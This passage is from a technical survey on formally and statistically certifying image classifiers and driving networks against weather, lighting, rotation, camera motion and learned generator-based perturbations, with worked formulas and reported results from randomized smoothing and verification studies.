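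| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane (0.40 m), certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane (0.11 m), certified | Stayed in lane (0.26 m), certified | Stayed in lane (0.16 m), certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane (0.59 m), not certified | Stayed in lane (0.30 m), not certified | Stayed in lane (0.67 m), certified |

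All six highway verdicts match the driving test results, as do four of the six for the arterial road. The two mismatches are for the network trained on all conditions, which passed the arterial driving tests in fog and at night but was not certified for either.

The certified low-sun case on the arterial road used all 0.67 metres available. The tolerance assumes the car starts in the centre of the lane, but this network was already up to 0.40 metres off-centre in clear conditions. Allowing for that would leave 0.27 metres and cut the tolerance by more than half.

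### Failures at intermediate strengths

Checking the clear-trained network on the arterial road only in full fog and full low sun would have missed that its average steering deviation exceeds the tolerance at intermediate strengths. The deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 at a fog strength of 0.41, and 0.37 in full low sun but 1.87 at a low-sun strength of 0.60. The fog result is marginal, since reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring it within the limit. The low-sun result would remain over the limit even with T = 1.5 seconds.

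Ghalan and colleagues attribute the car's lane departures, which occurred on every lap in both conditions, to these intermediate failures. But those laps were driven at a strength of 1, where the deviations were within the tolerance, so a failure at a strength of 0.41 cannot explain why the car left its lane. The verdicts match the driving results, but the criterion did not detect whatever went wrong at full strength.

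Averaging over the lap is a likely reason. The arterial lap has 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart. An error of three times the tolerance at 20 consecutive positions would last about half a minute, long enough to put the car well outside its lane, but would add only 0.45 of the tolerance to the average. Errors on left and right bends can also cancel. A proof that the average error is within tolerance therefore does not show that the car stays in its lane. Averaging over about two seconds would better match how the tolerance was derived, but would need more closely spaced frames.

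The two cases that passed on the road failed in the proof for a different reason. The proof also covers laps on which the strength of fog or night changes from one position to the next. For the network trained on all conditions, the deviation stayed within the tolerance at every constant strength, but when the strength varied, the deviation reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths that produce these values, so tighter bounds could not help. Fog does drift in patches, but night would not realistically change strength every 14 metres, always in the direction that worsens the steering.

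They point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive or sample. But 1,330 runs of the network would find the worst combination, because the average has one term per position and each position's worst strength can be found separately. Unlike those runs, the proof also covers the strengths between the ten.

The same calculations could also answer the narrower question that a test lap asks. If $U_{p,j}$ is the upper limit on the deviation at position p for piece j of the strength range, the two criteria are

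$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \max_j U_{p,j}}_{\text{strength varies along the road}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\max_j \frac{1}{P}\sum_p U_{p,j}}_{\text{one strength for the whole lap}},$$

where P is the number of positions. The lower limits work the same way. The second criterion is never stricter than the first and needs no further runs of the verifier. It might certify both cases.

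### Whether a half-blend looks like half the fog

Before settling on blends, Ghalan and colleagues tried the standard fog formula, whose density parameter has a physical meaning. Its images matched CARLA's rendered fog fairly well (R² = 0.848 for pixel values on the road), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. A generator can therefore produce images whose pixel values are close to the real ones and still be unsuitable for a proof, because the network may depend on the small part that differs. It is more useful to compare the network's outputs on both kinds of image, and this comparison must be repeated for each network.

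Blends avoid this problem at their two ends, which are the simulator's own frames. The frames in between need the same check. According to the standard formula, fog of half the density has a transmission of √t, where t is the transmission in full fog. A half-blend leaves (1 + t)/2 of the object's contrast, which is always at least as much:

$$\frac{1+t}{2} - \sqrt{t} = \frac{(1-\sqrt{t})^2}{2} \ge 0.$$

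In fog with a visibility of 60 metres, the half-blend and half-density fog differ little for nearby objects but greatly for distant ones. An object 10 metres away keeps 80% of its contrast in the half-blend and 78% in half-density fog, while an object 100 metres away keeps 50% and 8%. To match half-density fog, the blend would need a strength of 0.56 at 10 metres and 0.92 at 100 metres, so no single strength matches the whole scene. The failure at a strength of 0.41 therefore does not correspond to any single fog density, which matters more if the network relies on distant parts of the scene.

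Rendering fog at several densities from the same camera poses would let the specification follow a chain of short blends, from clear to light fog, to medium, to dense. With three equal steps in density, the error at the middle of the first step would be about 16 percentage points of contrast at 100 metres, instead of 42 for the single blend. *FogDrive* (2026) provides suitable sets of images, with about 660 CARLA scenes in clear air and three densities of fog. But it adds fog to the camera images with the standard formula, so they cannot be used to test how closely blends follow the simulator's own fog.

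For low sun and night, the problem goes beyond strength, because the blend misrepresents how the lighting changes. In the low-sun frames on the arterial road, the surrounding terrain shades the entire road. As the sun sinks, the edge of that shadow would move across the road, and the network might mistake it for a lane marking. The blend darkens the road gradually, so it never contains such an edge. At night the car's headlights come on, so a half-blend shows them at partial strength in fading daylight. The fog formula is not an easy alternative, because it assumes the same background light everywhere, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) describes as generally valid only in daytime.

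Real photographs cannot easily replace the simulator, because blending requires two frames from exactly the same camera pose. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a dataset of matched real scenes because its clear and bad-weather pictures came from separate drives and so differed in viewpoint. They also left out rain, which CARLA renders with random variation over time.

They had not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths where the calculations predict failure. They could test whether the steering criterion predicts lane departures by rendering both conditions at every step of a lap and giving the network their blend. Driving laps through rendered fog of intermediate density would test whether the blend represents the weather.

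## Statistical certificates from random sampling of the transformation

Deterministic verifiers pass bounds through every layer, so they can run out of time or memory on large networks. *Randomized smoothing* needs only the network's answers. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the majority vote. It then uses the winning class's share of the vote to calculate how far the image can change before another class could win. The certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%, and applies to the majority vote rather than the network's answer to a single image.

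### From a vote share to a range

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight robustness guarantee for classifiers smoothed by adding random noise to every pixel. They certified 49% of ImageNet photographs for changes with a 2-norm below 0.5, when no other certified method worked on that dataset. However, tilting the camera changes an image by far more than 0.5 in this norm.

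The same formula applies when the noise goes into a single parameter, such as a brightness shift. Let f be the ordinary network (the *base classifier*), and add to the image a random shift from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f is most likely to choose. If the winner's probability is at least $p_A$ and every other class's is at most $p_B$, then g gives the same answer for every brightness shift b with

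$$|b| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$. Setting $p_B = 1-p_A$ is always valid and simplifies the limit to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose that σ is 0.2 and that f recognises a car in 950 of 1,000 copies. The true probability may be below 95%, so the method uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact lower limit for a proportion, which is 93.2% at 99% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.932)$ is 1.49, the vote remains "car" for every shift of up to 0.30 in either direction.

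The formula assumes the base classifier that would lose its majority at the smallest brightening, which is one that recognises the car at every shift below a cutoff and at none above it. A cutoff of 0.30 makes this classifier right 93.2% of the time. Brightening the photograph by b moves all the random copies toward the cutoff, so the share of correct votes falls to $\Phi(1.49 - b/0.2)$, which reaches one half at b = 0.30.

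The 99% confidence refers to the random draw of copies. If an engineer repeated the procedure many times, at most about one run in 100 would overestimate the winner's probability, and only those runs could produce a false certificate. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% reduces the lower limit on the probability only to 91.0% and the range only to 0.27.

The number of copies also limits the range. Even if all copies agree, the range at 99% confidence cannot exceed 2.6σ with 1,000 copies or 3.3σ with 10,000.

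### Changes that compose

The argument needs a random shift of a brightened photograph to be equivalent to a single shift of the original. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, extended smoothing to every transformation φ with this kind of property. They call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter:

$$\varphi(\varphi(x,\alpha),\beta) = \varphi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta)).$$

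The function $\gamma_\alpha$ must also be smooth and reversible. For brightness, $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)$ is α + β. The same holds for Gaussian blur if the parameter is the squared radius. Combined contrast and brightness changes also compose, but their parameters do not simply add, because a contrast change rescales any earlier brightness shift.

Clipping breaks the rule, because a pixel of 0.8 that brightens by 0.4 clips to 1, and darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. TSS certifies the unclipped change, so its brightness certificates, like those of Elboher and colleagues, don't cover overexposed images. Li, Rimanic and colleagues also treat translation as composable if the software fills the gap by mirroring the image, but shifting a row of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 right by one and then back gives 1, 2, 3, 3. The rule holds for translation only if the software keeps the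 pixels that left the frame.

Their general theorem compares two distributions of the random parameter. $P_0$ is its distribution when the vote starts from the original image. $P_1$ is the equivalent distribution when the vote starts from the changed image. For continuous distributions such as the normal, define

$$\xi(p) = \min\{P_1(S) : P_0(S) \ge p\},$$

the smallest probability that $P_1$ can give to a set of parameters that had probability p under $P_0$. The vote cannot change if

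$$\xi(p_A) + \xi(1-p_B) > 1.$$

The winner keeps a probability of at least $\xi(p_A)$. The classes other than a given rival had a combined probability of at least $1-p_B$ and keep at least $\xi(1-p_B)$, so the rival has at most $1-\xi(1-p_B)$. The condition therefore requires the winner's lower bound to exceed the rival's upper bound. With normal noise and parameters that add, $\xi(p) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - |\alpha|/\sigma)$, and the condition becomes the earlier formula.

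The theorem also works with noise distributions chosen to suit the transformation. Blur can only increase, so TSS draws the squared blur radius from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. If the winning class has a probability of 93.2%, the certified range is 2.0 standard deviations of the noise for exponential noise and 1.5 for normal noise.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotating a photograph twice by 15 degrees gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30, because the software interpolates both times. Noise in the angle therefore does not meet the theorem's condition. TSS puts the noise in the pixels instead and covers the range of angles in four steps:

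1. Rotate the photograph to N evenly spaced angles.
2. Compute M, an upper limit on the 2-norm distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N samples. The tool measures distances on a finer grid of angles and adds a Lipschitz correction for the gaps, much as DeepG does for single pixels.
3. At each of the N angles, take a vote over copies with random noise in every pixel.
4. Check that the correct class wins every vote and that

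$$M < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\min_i\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{(i)}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B^{(i)})\right).$$

Every image in the range is then close enough to a sampled one that both must get the same vote. The finer grid takes little compute because it needs no votes. On CIFAR-10, computing M with 556 angles and 200 finer points between neighbours took less than 2 seconds. To avoid empty corners, the tool blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle, which removes about a fifth of the image from the network's input.

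The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs, with a failure probability of 0.1%. An ordinary network classifies 74.4% of them correctly.

| Change | Range | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Contrast | ±40% | 71.4% | 63.6% |
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 6 pixels | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% |
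| Rotation | ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% |

Noise added to every pixel explains much of the low accuracy in the last two rows. For rotation, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range of pixel values. Reducing it to 0.25 raised the accuracy on unaltered images to 55.6%, but only 9.8% could be certified. Increasing it to 1.0 lowered the accuracy on unaltered images to 32.2% and the certified percentage to 20.0%, both below their values at 0.5.

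Smoothing clearly helped with brightness. When Li, Rimanic and colleagues searched for damaging shifts within the range, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 18.4%, compared with a certified accuracy of 70.0% for the smoothed network. Under rotation attacks, the two networks did about equally well (37.0% for the ordinary network and 37.8% for the smoothed one). Under scaling attacks, the ordinary network did better, at 49.8% compared with 36.4%. Smoothing a network against scaling therefore provides a guarantee but may reduce its actual robustness somewhat.

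### Noise in the angle

Before TSS, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, had applied noise to the rotation angle and handled interpolation error separately. Their method takes a vote over randomly rotated copies of the image, and each copy's vote is decided by another vote over versions of that copy with pixel noise. The inner vote makes the answer insensitive to small pixel changes, including interpolation error. With 50 angles and 2,500 noisy versions of each rotated copy, one ImageNet photograph required about 125,000 evaluations and 100 seconds.

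Fischer and colleagues also considered a case that matters more in practice, where a deployed camera supplies an image that may already be tilted. The system needs to determine whether its answer would be the same for the upright original, which it never sees. If rotations composed exactly, it would be enough to check a large enough range of rotations around the tilted image. Because they do not, Fischer and colleagues compute pixel limits that contain every original that could have produced the image. This takes a lot of computation, so they also offer a weaker version that estimates a limit on the interpolation error from training images. The estimate should hold for a stated share of new images, such as 99%. They tested this version on 100 handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, and for 91 of them they certified that the answer was correct and matched the one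 for the original.

Certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees was 85% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and at most 12% on ImageNet. These are corrected figures, since the published version had a bug. For ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues estimated the worst interpolation error from 10 random angles, so the certificate holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

Without the inner vote, the method gives no certificate but still works well as a defence. On ImageNet, an attack that tried 100 rotations cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to 56%, and a vote over 1,000 rotated copies brought it back to 76%.

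### Noise in the camera's pose

Camera movements compose if software renders every view directly from a three-dimensional model instead of interpolating it from another view. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used this to certify networks that recognise 20 objects in a simulated room. The model of the room is a cloud of coloured points 2.5 millimetres apart. For each test image, the method renders 1,000 views from random nearby poses and takes a vote among the network's predictions. To certify a combined movement, it divides each component by the standard deviation of the noise along that axis. The square root of the sum of the squared results must be less than $\frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

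The certified accuracy of a ResNet-50, at 99% confidence, was 81.7% for movements of up to 10 centimetres toward or away from the object, 88.3% for rolls of up to 7 degrees and 96.7% for yaws of up to 2.5 degrees. Deterministic verifiers work with far smaller ranges on the same data. The benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples, for networks of four and six layers. These are 10,000 times smaller than 10 centimetres and 2.5 degrees, though proofs may be possible for larger ranges than the benchmark uses.

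The smoothed classifier is difficult to use on a robot because each answer requires many views from slightly different poses. The robot must either shake its camera or have a detailed model of the room and its contents. On a real robot arm, Hu, Liu and colleagues took 10 views per answer and reported no certificates. Voting raised accuracy under small movements by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis.

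*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the pixels instead of the camera pose, as TSS does for rotation. The system then needs only one view per answer, and it can render the sampled poses for the certificate in advance. For movements of up to 10 millimetres, it needed 3,500 rendered frames, compared with 10,000 for the earlier method. Its certified accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 49.1% for the earlier method with the same base network. At 20 millimetres, its certified accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 47.5% for the earlier method. One variant needs only the depth of the points visible from a single view, but it assumes that moving the camera would not bring any unseen surface to the front.

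### Work since 2022

*GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to more complex transformations that do not compose, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) gave a numerical procedure for combinations of transformations that do. More recent work has mostly aimed to recover lost accuracy, reduce the number of evaluations and handle new kinds of output.

A base classifier that was not trained on heavily noisy images classifies such images poorly. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy first with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. In the pixel-wise method for camera movement, this step raised certified accuracy at 10 millimetres from 22.3% to 39.2%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the remaining mismatch between the cleaned images and the classifier's training images.

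*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a certificate usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of an image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation, but their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over images and not for each one. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), a study of radar images, replaces the noise with generated views of the same target. With the same number of classifier evaluations, this method was much more accurate under attack than noise was, though accuracy under attack is not a certificate. Generating the views also takes extra computation.

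A robot's controller usually outputs a movement instead of a label, so a majority vote doesn't apply directly. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this line of work to bounds on the actions the controller can take when its camera view changes.

### Choosing a method and reading its failures

Durand and colleagues describe statistical methods as giving weaker guarantees than formal verification. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) argues that the possibility of false certificates makes these methods inadequate where safety is critical. For a single image, that possibility matters less than it seems, because requiring a failure probability of one in a million reduces the range in the brightness example by only a tenth. It matters more if a proof combines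 many certificates. A thousand certificates at 99% confidence each give no joint guarantee, but raising each to 99.9999% gives at least 99.9% confidence that they all hold.

The number of evaluations per answer is often the greater obstacle. The certificate covers only the vote, so an engineer can't rely on it after deploying the base network alone. Fischer and colleagues needed 5.4 seconds to vote over 1,000 rotated copies of an ImageNet image, mostly to rotate the copies. That is too slow for steering a car. Deterministic proofs suit small networks that must answer from one evaluation, when the image change has a formula with few parameters. Smoothing suits large networks, or ones whose weights are unavailable, when there is time for a vote.

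A smoothed classifier returns no answer, or *abstains*, when the copies disagree too much. It can do so even inside a certified range. In the brightness example, the winner is guaranteed only 51.5% of the votes in the long run at a shift of 0.29, and a fresh draw of 1,000 copies would often be too small to distinguish that share from a tie. Abstentions are therefore to be expected near the edge of the range.

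A small certified range can have several causes. If nearly all the copies agree, the number of copies may be limiting the range. With a standard deviation of 20 pixels, TSS certified no ImageNet photographs for translations of 100 pixels, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can certify a range of only about 76 pixels. Increasing the standard deviation to 40 pixels raised certified accuracy to 55.4%. If the copies disagree, training the base network on the same random changes can help. In the simulated room, this raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy for 10-centimetre movements from 55.8% to 81.7%. For methods that sample angles or poses, the samples may also be too far apart. With pixel noise and yaws of up to 0.25 degrees, certified accuracy rose from 8.3% with 1,000 poses to 15.0% with 5,000, but more poses didn't raise it further.

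An average certified range can also mislead if it leaves out failures. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) averages the range only over images that the classifier classifies correctly without abstaining. In its tests, stronger noise sometimes lowered accuracy while the average range grew. Certified accuracy at a fixed range avoids this problem because it counts every abstention and wrong answer as a failure.

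## Learning image variations from data and verifying a classifier against them

The certificates described so far need a rule that turns one image into another, such as a rotation formula, a model of the scene or a blend of two simulated frames. No simple formula describes how snow changes a street sign or how a room looks when its lamp moves, but a camera can record the scene before and after. With enough of these image pairs, an engineer can train a generator that takes an original image and a few latent variables and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is every image the generator can produce from a given original while the latent variables stay within a ball. As with the formulas, the verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network, here with the latent variables as its only inputs.

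### Two pixels and one latent variable

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and a classifier answers "car" whenever the score x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 is positive. A generator trained on pairs of images brightens the first pixel by 0.2 and darkens the second by 0.1 for each unit of a latent variable z:

$$g(z) = (0.5+0.2z,\; 0.5-0.1z), \qquad 0\le z\le 2.$$

The joined network's score is 0.5 − 0.1z. Its lowest value is 0.3, at z = 2, so the classifier outputs "car" on the whole set.

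Pixel limits cannot certify the same images. The first pixel reaches 0.9, so a max-norm ball around the original needs a radius of 0.4 to contain the set. That ball also contains (0.1, 0.1), which scores −1.1. Giving each pixel its own range, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.5, is tighter but still includes (0.5, 0.3), which scores −0.1. As in the two-neuron example, the proof must use the fact that both pixels depend on the same input, here z.

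Now suppose the generator is wrong, and the real change darkens the second pixel by 0.3 per unit. At z = 1 the camera records (0.7, 0.2), which scores −0.2, so the classifier fails. The proof still holds for every image the generator produces, but it doesn't cover this one. The closest generated image is (0.78, 0.36), at a distance of 0.18 in the 2-norm. Since the score changes by at most √10 per unit of distance, the certified margin of 0.3 guarantees correct classification only within 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, of a generated image. Whether a generator is accurate enough therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the images.

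### The conditional variational autoencoder

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), a generator that trains together with two helper networks. The *encoder* receives the original image x and its altered version x̃, and outputs a normal distribution over latent variables that could account for the change. The *decoder* g(z, x) receives the original and a random draw z from that distribution, and tries to reproduce the altered image. The *prior network* receives only the original and outputs a distribution of latent variables for the changes that might occur. Apart from constants and weights, training minimises the average over z of

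$$\tfrac12\|\tilde x - g(z,x)\|_2^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big),$$

where q is the encoder's distribution and p the prior network's. The KL divergence measures how much q differs from p. Without this term, the encoder could pack a full description of the altered image into latent values that the prior network would never predict.

The finished perturbation set needs only the prior network and the decoder:

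$$S(x) = \{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x) : \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation from the prior network, so u is measured in standard deviations. To choose the radius ε, Wong and Kolter encoded held-out pairs and took the smallest ball that contained the centres of all their distributions. For corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs this gave ε = 28, although three quarters of the codes lay within 10.2. Because the ball must contain every centre, one unusual pair can determine its size. They generally prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a small set would leave out possible attacks.

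### Two conditions for a good set

Wong and Kolter state two conditions that relate the set to a real pair (x, x̃):

- *Necessary subset*: the set contains an image within a distance δ of x̃. If this holds, a search for the classifier's worst case does not miss real changes by more than δ.
- *Sufficient likelihood*: random draws from the set have a high enough probability of producing x̃. This makes the draws useful as extra training images.

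They prove that a low training loss implies both. For the first, let e be the average squared error of the decoder's reconstructions for the pair. Take a ball around the encoder's mean that holds a share 1 − α of its random draws. Some point in the ball must have a squared error of at most e/(1 − α), since otherwise the ball alone would push the average above e. With 90% of the draws, for example, some point has an error of at most 1.11e. The KL term limits how far the encoder's distribution can lie from the prior network's, so a larger ball around the prior network's mean contains the same point. Its radius is

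$$\varepsilon = B\,r + \sqrt{K_1+\dots+K_k},$$

where r is the radius of the first ball in standard deviations, the $K_i$ limit the KL divergence in each of the k latent variables, and B is a factor of at least 1 that approaches 1 as the $K_i$ shrink.

For the second condition, they prove that the average squared error over random draws from the prior network's ball is at most eH/(1 − α). The factor H grows exponentially with the KL limits, so the bound can be very loose.

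The theorems explain why the method can work, but they do not cover the sets used in the experiments. The CIFAR-10 generator has about 500 latent variables, which makes r about 22. The average KL divergence of 69 adds at least 8 more, so the first theorem would need a radius above 30 for a typical pair, but Wong and Kolter used 28. They support the smaller set with measurements on test pairs. Those measurements provide little evidence about a new photograph whose altered version nobody has recorded, unless the photograph resembles the test data.

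Neither theorem limits what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that has a single spike. As the spike becomes taller and narrower, the function's average falls toward zero while its maximum grows without limit. A generator can likewise have a low average error and still produce a few images that are unrelated to the real change. The verifier has to check those images too, so verification can fail because the classifier gets one of them wrong, even if it classifies every real image correctly.

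### Digits, corruptions and lamps

In the first of their three data settings, Wong and Kolter knew the correct set of variations because they created the variations themselves. They rotated handwritten digits by up to 45 degrees, resized them by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 and placed them at random positions in a larger frame. A generator trained on one altered copy of each digit approximated new test pairs about as well as one given fresh copies throughout training.

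The second setting used twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs at their highest strength, including blurs, snow, fog and JPEG compression. On test pairs, the average squared error was 0.005 for the closest image in the set and 0.029 for random images from the set. Wong and Kolter trained classifiers in several ways and attacked them by searching the latent ball for images that caused mistakes. Radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 correspond to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the corruptions' codes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

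| Training images | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Real corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random images from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Attacks found in the latent ball | 94.6 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

The second column of figures is good evidence for the generator, because training on its images gave higher accuracy on real corruptions than training on the real corruptions themselves. The attack columns are tests. A stronger search might find more mistakes, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower. (The paper's text compares 66% with 17.8% for training on real corruptions, but those figures come from different radii. At a radius of 3.9, the comparison is 66.1% with 37.2%.)

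Wong and Kolter also produced certificates by adding random noise to the latent variables and taking a vote among the classifier's predictions, as in the smoothing method for brightness. These certificates are statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error per image. The best classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at a radius of 3.9, and no classifier certified any image at a radius of 10.2.

The size of the noise may explain the failure at the larger radius. To certify 10.2 in principle, the method needs noise with a standard deviation of 3.19 in every latent variable. With about 500 variables, a typical draw then lies about 71 from the centre, far outside the ball of radius 28, so the classifier votes mostly on images the generator never trained to produce. (The paper gives the typical distance as 23, which matches a standard deviation of 1.)

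The third setting used a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Under attack at the full radius of 17, a network trained on attacks labelled 35.4% of pixels correctly, compared with 27.1% for one trained directly on the photographs. At a radius of 7.35, the median distance of the codes, smoothing certified 12.4% of pixels. Some images near the full radius have dark shadows that hide the objects, so it may be unfair to expect the original labels there.

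### Exact proofs along a line

A deterministic verifier has to propagate bounds through the generator, which smoothing treats as a black box. With linear bounds, a single pass must also certify averages of the images, as it does for rotation. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev encountered this problem with faces in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), because averaging a head turned left with the same head turned right produces a nonsensical image.

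Their tool, ApproxLine (later renamed GenProve), follows the curved path of images instead:

1. It encodes two images and draws a straight line between their codes.
2. At each layer, it cuts the line wherever the input to a ReLU crosses zero. Each piece then stays straight as it passes through the layer, so a chain of straight segments represents the set exactly.
3. If the chain becomes too long, it replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which it passes on by interval arithmetic.
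4. Every segment and box keeps a record of its share of the original line. At the end, the tool adds up the shares that certainly have the required property to get a lower limit, and the shares that might have it to get an upper limit.

In the paper's small example, a layer cuts a chain of four segments into six. The tool merges five of these, which make up 60% of the original line, into one box. Every point in the box is classified correctly, which proves that at least 60% of the line is correct, with no sampling error. The last segment contains at least one misclassified point.

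Mirman and colleagues tested the tool on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of celebrities. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the classifier, which detects 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young", had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs, the tool computed upper and lower limits that differed by less than 0.002 on average, in under 30 seconds. Keeping every segment often used up the graphics processor's 12 gigabytes of memory, random sampling with 99.99% confidence often exceeded the 60-second limit, and a faster method based on convex sets failed to prove anything.

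To imitate a turning head, Mirman and colleagues drew a line between the codes of a photograph and its mirror image. Even with the worst of four generators, the classifier's answer stayed the same along the whole line for 32 of the 40 attributes. They also added a moustache to one face by moving its code in a fixed direction, and the answer provably never changed for 30 attributes. For "no beard", the share of the line on which it stayed the same was between 83.52% and 83.53%.

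These proofs apply to networks of nearly 100,000 neurons, but each covers only one line through the latent space. A face that turns and smiles at once probably lies off that line. The shares are also measured in latent distance, so 83.5% of the line may not correspond to 83.5% of the moustache's growth, and is even less likely to correspond to the probability of encountering such a face.

### Generators that end in a sigmoid

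ApproxLine needs networks built from straight pieces, but image generators commonly end in a sigmoid, the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−v)) that turns any number v into a pixel value between 0 and 1. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, built a verifier for this case and used it with Wong and Kolter's type of generator. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 sigmoids, one per colour value. Describing all of them finely from the start would slow the verifier down, so the tool adds detail only where a failed proof shows that it is needed:

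1. It encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines and runs the verifier.
2. If the proof succeeds, the property holds for the real network.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool checks whether each sigmoid's output is correct for its input. If they all are, the counterexample is real.
4. Otherwise, the tool adds bounds that exclude the false values, and runs the verifier again.

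Each new bound consists of two lines that meet on the curve. Suppose a sigmoid's input can range from −2 to 3, and a counterexample gives it an input of 1 and an output of 0.60 instead of the correct 0.73. The tool can add a lower bound that passes through (1, 0.73), with a slope of 0.24 to the left and 0.11 to the right. This bound never rises above the curve across the range, so it excludes the false point but no point on the curve. The tool adds up to 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

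Adding the refinement to the verifier increased the average certified radius by about 5% to 13%, but the runs usually took several times as long. The networks were small. For MNIST, the generator had one hidden layer of 400 units, and the classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64. The CIFAR-10 classifier had two convolutional layers with three filters each and a layer of 25 units. All generators had eight latent variables. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the tool certified within 20 minutes each, for latent radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

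| Change | MNIST (0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5) | CIFAR-10 (0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 / 96 / 89 | 97 / 96 / 86 |
| Contrast | 90 / 85 / 74 | 97 / 95 / 77 |
| Gaussian blur | 86 / 79 / 65 | 100 / 99 / 94 |
| Scaling | 95 / 84 / 3 | – |
| Rotation | 51 / 11 / 1 | – |
| Shearing | 76 / 4 / 0 | – |
| Fog | – | 84 / 64 / 11 |

These proofs about the joined networks are deterministic, and they provide information that test accuracy does not. Under the generator's shearing, two MNIST classifiers with different training had similar accuracy, at 78.7% and 79.5%, but at a radius of 0.1 the tool certified 37.0% of images for the first and 73.8% for the second. A classifier trained on the generator's own images reached 86.6%.

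Wu and colleagues recommend that people inspect the counterexamples, because a failure may come from the generator. If the image is a plausible sheared digit, the classifier needs improving, but if it is a smudge, the generator needs more training data in that part of its range.

### Generating images from the state of the scene

In the experiments above, the label comes from a photograph, and the proof assumes that it still applies after the change. A generator that receives the physical state of the scene removes the need for this assumption. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained one that draws a lane marking from the car's distance d to the line and its yaw angle θ. A second network f estimates the distance from the image, and the property is

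$$|f(g(d,\theta)) - d| \le 0.25 \text{ metres}$$

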